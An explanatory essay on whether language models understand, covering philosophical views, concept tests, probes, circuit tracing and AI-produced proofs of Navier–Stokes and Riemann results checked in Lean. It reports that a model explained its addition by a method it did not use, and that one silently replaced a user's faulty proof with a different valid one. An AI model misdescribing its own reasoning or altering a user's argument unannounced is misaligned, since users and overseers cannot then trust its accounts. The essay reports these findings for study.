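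| Mollo and Millière | Internal states that training preserved because they track things in the world | Yes, with evidence about the training |
| Dennett | Enough of the competences that make up comprehension | Yes, by degrees |
| Cappelen and Dever | Behaviour that people can observe as understanding and answering | Only to a limited extent |

Searle says it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing else about it, but he would withdraw the attribution on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. Finding an elaborate model of the world inside the program wouldn't change his mind, since he would regard it as more formal structure. Brain research could reveal which causal powers matter for understanding, and engineers might then build them into a machine, but Searle would still deny that a program alone was enough.

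Bender and Koller's claim about text-only systems is equally hard to refute by pointing to what a system can do. If such a system gave perfect advice about bears, they could say that it had learned which words go together. Experiments could help show whether other kinds of training supply what text lacks, which is the more relevant question for current chatbots.

On the opposite side, Cappelen and Dever can attribute many of a language model's failures to its being an unfamiliar kind of mind. They also argue that interpretability research can't discover the model's mental states. Few results could therefore count against their view. Anyone who thinks that only a conscious being can mean something would be just as hard to persuade with tests of language.

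Research on actual models could do more to support or weaken the other positions. Suppose researchers found an internal state that tracked whether an infection was bacterial, and showed that training had preserved it because it led to correct advice about antibiotics. Mollo and Millière would have grounds to say that the state was about bacteria. Piantadosi and Hill would want to know how it related to the model's other states, and Dennett would ask what else the model could do with it. Searle would accept the finding and still say that the computer did not understand what bacteria were.

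## What do tests and inspections of models show about their understanding?

Researchers can look for functional understanding by testing a model's answers or by inspecting the computation that produces them. A right answer on its own is weak evidence. If a model correctly answers that amoxicillin won't cure influenza, the same question may have appeared thousands of times in its training text. The wording of a question may also reveal the answer. If "no" is nearly always the right answer to questions that begin "Can antibiotics cure", a model could do well on them without using the name of the disease.

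In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag on many of the horse photographs. They compared it to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended movements.

Better tests use cases that the model can't have seen, such as poems published after its training ended. Researchers can also ask about the same fact in different ways. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent's name only 33% of the time. People also recall some facts more easily in one direction, but a right answer to one question didn't reliably show that GPT-4 could use the same fact to answer another.

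In an early study of comprehension, first released in 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues gave seven models and 400 people very short new texts and repeated the questions about them. One text said that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. As a group, the models did no better than chance, and they often changed their answers when asked again. Those models are now obsolete, so the study mainly shows how badly a fluent model could read at the time.

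### Defining a concept and using it

A more demanding test asks a model to use a concept as well as define it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from why exams work for people. A few well-chosen questions can reveal whether a person has a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake.

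Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. An interpretation of a concept sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid. If a person's interpretation agrees with the correct one on the whole keystone, it agrees everywhere. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it could agree with the correct interpretation on the keystone and differ from it elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

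In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first had to define a concept. It then had to classify examples, write an example under certain constraints, and edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples for the models to classify, and psychologists labelled Reddit posts for biases such as catastrophizing.

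The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still made many mistakes in using it:

| Task | Wrong answers, average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Writing an example | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing a text | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The published figure for classification, 0.55, is twice the error rate, not a failure rate of 55%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for this task because guessing would get half the answers right, so 1 on their scale means no better than guessing.

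Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent. Each model wrote either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but still failed 52% of the editing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 may have applied some concepts consistently but wrongly.

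In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. About 31% of the time, their grades conflicted with their own answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But in the example they print, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. A person who made this grading mistake would usually still be credited with understanding what a cousin is.

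### Are the potemkins real?

One objection is that a definition alone is too small a keystone. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystones, which also required correct answers to several classification questions. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. This is a strict standard, though, since a model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

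The tasks may also have been hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. A model might have to write an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or a story that showed two psychological biases while avoiding a third. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that they say no person who understood the concept would make. Error rates for people on the same tasks would be stronger evidence. Some of the literary concepts also depend on sounds and syllables, which a model that processes text as tokens cannot access directly.

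People, too, can define a concept and fail to use it correctly. A pupil who has memorised a rule about antibiotics can recite it and still misapply it. Models would be distinctive in their pattern of errors, such as explaining a rhyme scheme, immediately breaking it and then recognising the mistake.

These objections make the exact rates doubtful, and newer models may do much better. Even so, a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could write or edit an example, so a high score on an exam made up mostly of definitions would also be weak evidence of that ability.

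### Probes and interventions

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks a concept or because it has the concept and fails to use it. To find out which, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each layer of the network, every token has its own long list of these numbers.

The simplest tool is the linear probe, which researchers have also used to detect whether a persuasion attempt is succeeding. To find out whether a model represents the language of a passage, they could:

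1. Run the model on many Spanish and French passages and record the activations at one layer.
2. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for Spanish passages and low for French ones.
3. Apply the same weights to passages that they had held back, and count how often the sum gives the right language.

As with the persuasion probe, success would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

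Interventions can show whether a pattern in a model's activations helps to produce its answer. For instance, researchers can give the model a Spanish passage, replace the pattern for Spanish with the one for French, and let the model finish its computation. If it now answers that the passage is in French, the pattern helped to produce the answer. Researchers should also try an equally large change in a random direction, since any big enough disturbance can alter an answer.

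In a well-known early example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network in 2022 on millions of sequences of legal moves from the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. A probe could then recover from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of about 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe would read a disc as having changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have memorised the answers.

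The first successful probes were more complex than a weighted sum. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum was enough if the probe identified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers test for a human description of the board when the network uses a different one.

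### Good predictions without the underlying law

An internal representation of the board is some evidence of understanding, but the network might use it for only one task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what models carry over to new tasks. They gave a trained model a small set of new examples and watched how it generalised. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so the rule a model tends to follow reveals its assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias.

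For Othello, the new task could be to learn labels of 0 or 1 that the researchers had assigned to boards at random. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A model that thinks in terms of boards should give those sequences the same label, and should often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues measure the two tendencies separately, over many sets of random labels:

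respecting the state = probability of the same prediction, given the same board

distinguishing the state = 1 − probability of the same prediction, given different boards

A model that always predicted 1 would score a perfect 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a good result requires high scores on both. The Othello models had only a weak tendency to generalise by board. They tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, even if the discs were in different places. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because a network could work out the board to find the legal moves and then rely on the moves alone when it learned something new.

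Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network could get from Kepler, who described the planets' orbits, to Newton, who explained them with a law of gravity. They trained a network on simulated positions of planets moving around a sun, and it predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions, the results made no physical sense and changed with the part of the data they used.

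The network may have gotten the forces wrong partly because it didn't keep track of each planet's mass. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit hardly does, so a network can predict orbits without that information. Mass stays constant along a single orbit, though, so this wouldn't explain why the network also got the pattern of forces along an orbit wrong.

The network had functional understanding of orbits but not of gravity. It also lacked explanatory understanding, since it could not infer what would follow from the law that produced its data. The result shows that a model can predict accurately, even in new cases of the same kind, without learning the principle that a scientist would most want. It doesn't extend directly to chatbots, which are trained on physics textbooks as well as numbers.

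### Tracing a computation

Probes look for something that researchers have already thought of. Circuit tracing tries to map how a model gets from a question to an answer without deciding beforehand what the steps are. The Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method:

1. Researchers train a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original but breaks its activations into features, each of which responds to something people can often recognise, such as mentions of Texas.
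2. They run it on one prompt and draw a graph of which features activated which others and led to the answer.
3. They suppress or swap features in the original model to check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it could have done by associating Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin. But the graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

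The model therefore did use the intermediate step, and could do so with a different state. But the graph also had a link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time, so neither process alone describes how it reached the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total at roughly 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

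The model hadn't used that method. It had probably learned the explanation from text in which people explain addition, and had separately learned to add because training rewarded correct totals. For functional understanding, the method matters more than the description of it. The model added 36 and 59 using parts that also work for other sums, rather than looking up the answer in a list. The same last-digit features were active when it predicted the year in a journal citation. Someone who judged the model only by its explanation would have misidentified the skill it had.

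Circuit tracing is also limited. Its graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and a graph for one prompt may not apply to another. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so they show that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### Concepts a model can put into words

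A later study from Anthropic examined many prompts at once and more recent models. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, at that point and later, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

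J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and h<sub>final</sub> is the list at the last layer, which the model uses to produce its next token. Multiplying a layer's activations by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens name the concepts that the model is disposed to mention. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention a concept, such as spiders, from effects specific to one sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table of rates of change.

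Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer, but they found it in the middle layers using the lens. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fit the new one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work merely because the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8".

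A concept is more useful if it works for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues took questions about France, such as its capital, language and continent, and replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, using the same swap for every question. They did the same for months, animals and numbers. The answers changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. This is decent evidence of a reusable concept of France, but much weaker evidence that a model stores everything it can talk about in the same way.

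Another experiment showed a difference between using a concept and reporting it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

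After the swap, the model could write in Spanish but got the name of the language wrong. In the Potemkin study, by contrast, models described a concept correctly but failed to use it. If describing and using a concept can rely on different parts of a model, training could improve one ability and leave the other weak. That would explain some potemkins, although neither study tested this explanation.

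The researchers also removed the ten most active of these patterns at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version of this treatment, the model answered almost none of the two-step questions, but its scores on a standard multiple-choice exam and on judging whether a review was positive hardly changed. A model can evidently do well on such an exam without the representations it needs for multi-step reasoning. It also coped better with mathematics problems when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

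### What Gurnee and colleagues claim

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that most of what the brain does is automatic. People become conscious of the small part that reaches a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the patterns they found play a similar role. A model can report them, call them up when asked and reason with them, although they account for less than a tenth of the variation in its activations.

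They don't claim the model has the whole architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. They also say the lens captures the workspace only approximately. It can detect only concepts that fit into a single token, and they can't make sense of some of its readings. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them, so its output doesn't reveal whether the model represents a spider as having eight legs or the three ideas are merely active together.

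Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also note that people often invent explanations of their own thinking, so the mismatch between how a model adds and how it says it adds has human parallels.

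Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two other researchers who study AI consciousness were more reserved. They find strong evidence that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but inconclusive evidence that these belong to one unified system. They point out that the lens selects patterns for their influence on later text, so the patterns might have little else in common. The first finding is enough for functional understanding, since a concept can help a model reason whether or not it shares a workspace with other concepts. The commentary also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. The replication matters because Gurnee and colleagues work for the company whose models they mainly studied.

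### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz propose using findings like these to ask how a model understands, instead of whether it does. They distinguish three levels of understanding.

At the first level, conceptual understanding, a model has an internal feature that connects the different ways something can appear. A feature for Texas that responds to its name, its cities and its history would qualify. At the second level, which they call state-of-the-world understanding, a model links such features into facts and tracks changes. The Othello network did this for a very small world when it updated its internal representation of the board after each move.

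A model reaches the highest level, principled understanding, when it stops relying on a collection of separate facts and finds a mechanism that generates them. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this happening in a small network in 2023. They trained it on some of the possible sums in clock arithmetic with 113 hours, in which 100 + 20 is 7. The network first memorised those sums and failed on the others. After much more training, it got nearly all the others right. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation.

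The proposal distinguishes between systems that might score the same on a test. The orbit network and a network that had found Newton's law could predict planetary motion equally well, but only the second would have principled understanding. Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a vast table, would not reach even the first level. Anyone who, like Robert Brandom, equates understanding with practical mastery will object that the mechanism shouldn't matter if the performance is the same. But in practice the performance rarely stays the same for long, because a principle applies to new cases that a list of facts doesn't cover.

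A harder problem is that large models often use several mechanisms for one task, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Dallas and with addition. Beckmann and Queloz regard these "parallel mechanisms" as a major difference from human understanding. A model might have a principled circuit for a problem and still answer by a shortcut when the wording favours it. Its grade would then depend on the question, and finding the circuit once would not guarantee that the model used it again.

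### Functional understanding, and what it leaves open

The swaps give the best evidence that some models have functional understanding. A model that answers "6" after researchers replace its internal pattern for a spider with the one for an ant is not retrieving a stored answer to the written question. A pattern that the model uses for questions about capitals, languages and continents is not tied to one familiar question. Current models have at least some of this understanding, for some concepts.

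Models' understanding is uneven even within one concept. The models in the Potemkin study were right about 72% of the time when classifying examples, but 60% of the time when writing and editing them. If the pass mark were an average score of 0.7, the example threshold in *Understanding Understanding*, they would narrowly pass at classifying and fail at writing and editing. Asking what those models could do with haikus or dominated strategies is more informative than asking whether they understood them. Likewise, a hospital that wanted a chatbot to advise on antibiotics would have to test its advice, including in awkward cases, rather than its definition of an antibiotic.

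None of this settles whether the model has intentional understanding. Searle's objection applies to the pattern for "spider" as much as to any other symbol, and Mollo and Millière would still ask why training preserved it. The Othello network shows why it is hard to tell by inspection alone whether a pattern survived because it tracked the world or because it helped to predict text. Each sequence of moves fixes the position of every disc, so a network that kept perfect track of the text would also keep perfect track of the board. Researchers could change the network's activations, see its predicted moves change, and still disagree about whether anything inside it was about a board.

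## What have AI systems discovered, and how much of the route can be inspected?

Researchers can often test what an AI system produces without knowing how well the system understands it. When a system produces a new proof or a promising drug, they can ask whether the result can be checked, whether the process can be traced, and what the developer has disclosed. A single discovery may be open to inspection in some of these ways but not others.

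### AlphaFold and halicin

Biology provided two early cases. The first was AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered in the CASP contest in 2020. Contestants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Experimenters had worked out the shapes but not yet published them, so contestants couldn't copy the answers. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and a prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. DeepMind published the code and trained weights in 2021. Biologists could then run the model and test any prediction that mattered to them, but they couldn't tell from the weights how it got from a sequence to a shape.

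Also in 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues described an antibiotic they named halicin in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*. They trained a network on 2,335 molecules, labelled by whether each stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and used it to rank about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. They tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory, and 51 inhibited the bacterium. One of these was halicin, which other researchers had once studied as a diabetes treatment. It also worked against infections in mice.

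The network gave each molecule a score but no explanation of how it would harm bacteria, so Stokes and colleagues had to investigate that separately. Their experiments suggested that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which the cell needs to produce energy. They still could not explain why the network had picked halicin.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

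On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For an incompressible fluid of density 1, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side gives its causes. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time.

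The Clay Institute poses the Navier–Stokes problem in four versions, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) notes. Versions A and B say that the fluid's motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D say that the motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D for a fluid that starts at rest and always has finite energy.

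Rearranging the first equation shows why this was hard:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

It is easy to write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast and calculate the force needed to drive it, but that force would normally become infinite too. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin as it speeds up. The terms on the right of the equation for the force grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

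The result doesn't show that a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, says mathematicians disputed OpenAI's use of a specially designed force because they regard the problem without such a force as the central question. But Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, accepted that OpenAI had solved it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

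### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI staff set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1, after hearing a rumour that two had been solved. The agents ran on the internal model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another.

Staff steered the search. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched to a newer version of the model. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof.

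The agents sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them all. Someone could search the messages to find out when an agent first proposed the vortex, but, as in the cap-set case, this wouldn't reveal what in the model's weights led to the proposal. OpenAI's announcement gives message totals but not the messages themselves. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the agents' search, because the company had not released the model. Even with access, few could afford the computing, which an OpenAI researcher estimated at several million dollars.

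Mathematicians can identify much of the human work behind the proof from the published literature. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity by combining an infinite series of smooth "layers". By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but combining the layers made the outside force too irregular. OpenAI's agents apparently found a way to keep the force smooth, but mathematicians can't follow how they found it.

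### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A released model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. de Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, illustrates Lean with a tiny problem: define a whole number called "large" and prove that 37 is less than "large". His solution defines it as 38. In outline, the check works as follows:

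1. A person or a model writes the definitions and the statement in Lean.
2. They write a proof, usually as a series of short commands. One command might tell Lean to settle the question by calculation.
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete formal proof. It might replace "large" with 38, replace 37 < 38 with its definition, 38 ≤ 38, and apply the rule that every number is less than or equal to itself.
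4. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's rules. It rejects the proof if any step fails.
5. The user asks Lean which axioms, or unproved assumptions, the proof depends on.

Lean's kernel checks the finished proof, so people have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof or the commands that expanded it. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and have independent programs check it.

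A Lean proof is a complete record of why a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show how the agents found the proof. They might have tried thousands of bad ideas first, and none of those would appear in the finished proof.

### What Lean leaves to human judgement

The kernel can't check whether a statement is the one people meant to prove. If de Moura had wanted a prime number greater than 37 but forgotten to write "prime", Lean would still have accepted 38. For Navier–Stokes, people need to confirm that the Lean definitions of a smooth force, finite energy and a solution match those of the Clay Institute. A careless definition of "smooth" might allow a force with sudden jumps, and Lean could then accept a valid proof of an easier theorem. The assumptions might also contradict one another, in which case any conclusion would follow.

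People also have to check the axioms. Lean has three standard ones, including a form of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept. An author can add others, which might be false or assume the conclusion. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a file compile with a gap in the proof, though the gap appears in the list of axioms.

A tool called Comparator checks that a submitted proof proves exactly the statement kept in a separate file, but it can't check whether that statement is the right one. A copy of OpenAI's project notes on CodeKK points to instructions for using Comparator.

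Mathematicians documented these checks in unusual detail for another result. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

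- The statement already belonged to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the Mathlib statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first point is especially reassuring, because Alpöge couldn't have made the problem easier by misstating it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, according to the full statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Those proofs rely on set theory, so some assumptions always remain.

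### The paper and the code

OpenAI's Lean proof does not guarantee that the 166-page paper is also correct, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains. One of its examples is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this claim and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proved the claim but did not show that the user's argument was correct.

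This can happen because the model keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean doesn't compare the result with the English text, so the model can fix a mistake or switch to another method without anyone noticing.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives (rates of change) of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different method. Since Lean accepts the complete proof, the final theorem evidently doesn't need the paper's versions of these estimates. Without claiming that the paper is wrong, the researchers argue that mathematicians should review it like any other, because the Lean check doesn't cover its reasoning.

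Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

### How far had checking come by December 2026?

By December, mathematicians had better reason to accept the theorem than to accept every argument in the paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on September 22 that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to read, which raises a separate concern about lost understanding. After a meeting at the Royal Society on October 29, Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians had been trying to follow the proof since its release.

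The Clay Institute had not awarded a prize. ERR Novaator's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* explained in late November or early December that the institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and a two-year wait, during which mathematicians must come to accept the solution. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money. The lack of a prize is therefore weak evidence of whether the proof is correct.

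On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed the stronger result, that a fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force. In the following days, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.

### Hundreds of manuscripts, and one that stayed private

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives a lower count of 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors.

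The warning is against treating the collection as 722 established theorems. A specialist has to read the argument in any manuscript that has no Lean proof. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to get through the whole collection. Lean proofs reduce that work, but someone still has to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. The Navier–Stokes paper also shows that a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written argument beside it is correct.

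Developers also differ in which parts of a proof they publish. On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on November 10 they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that the Lean version matched the problem, a check that Lean leaves to people. They published that version but not the written proof, which they said they didn't claim to understand fully.

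| Result | What its authors or reviewers published | What readers still lacked in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A 166-page paper and a Lean proof | A Lean proof that follows the paper's argument |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | About 1 million lines of Lean | The 1,147-page written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note | A full written proof |
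| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | A 79-page paper | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

Alpöge's note includes a little more detail about how the Riemann proof was produced. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the general approach and Claude then supplied key steps. He admitted that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Alpöge directed the search and can say why he started where he did, but he can't yet fully explain how the proof reaches its conclusion.

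### Who made the discovery?

Checking a proof also doesn't show whose unpublished work may have contributed to it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes, using Claude and Codex. By August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof that a fluid governed by the Euler equations can develop a singularity under an outside force. Rumours about this work prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and claims priority for Navier–Stokes.

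Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, so he asked OpenAI whether its model had access to them or had trained on them. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but that the company didn't answer when he asked again about training. Buckmaster said he wasn't making an accusation.

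In its announcement, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products probably didn't help improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. Outsiders can compare the published proofs, but similarities wouldn't establish copying, since both teams drew on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. They would need OpenAI's records to determine whether the pair's data helped improve the models.

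Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) emphasises that the dispute gives researchers a reason to hesitate before entering unpublished ideas into a chatbot. Willison reports that OpenAI was willing to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result, but not to include Alpöge, because he worked for a competitor. On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI later set up an independent group to advise on reviewing and sharing new results, although NPR notes that the group has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

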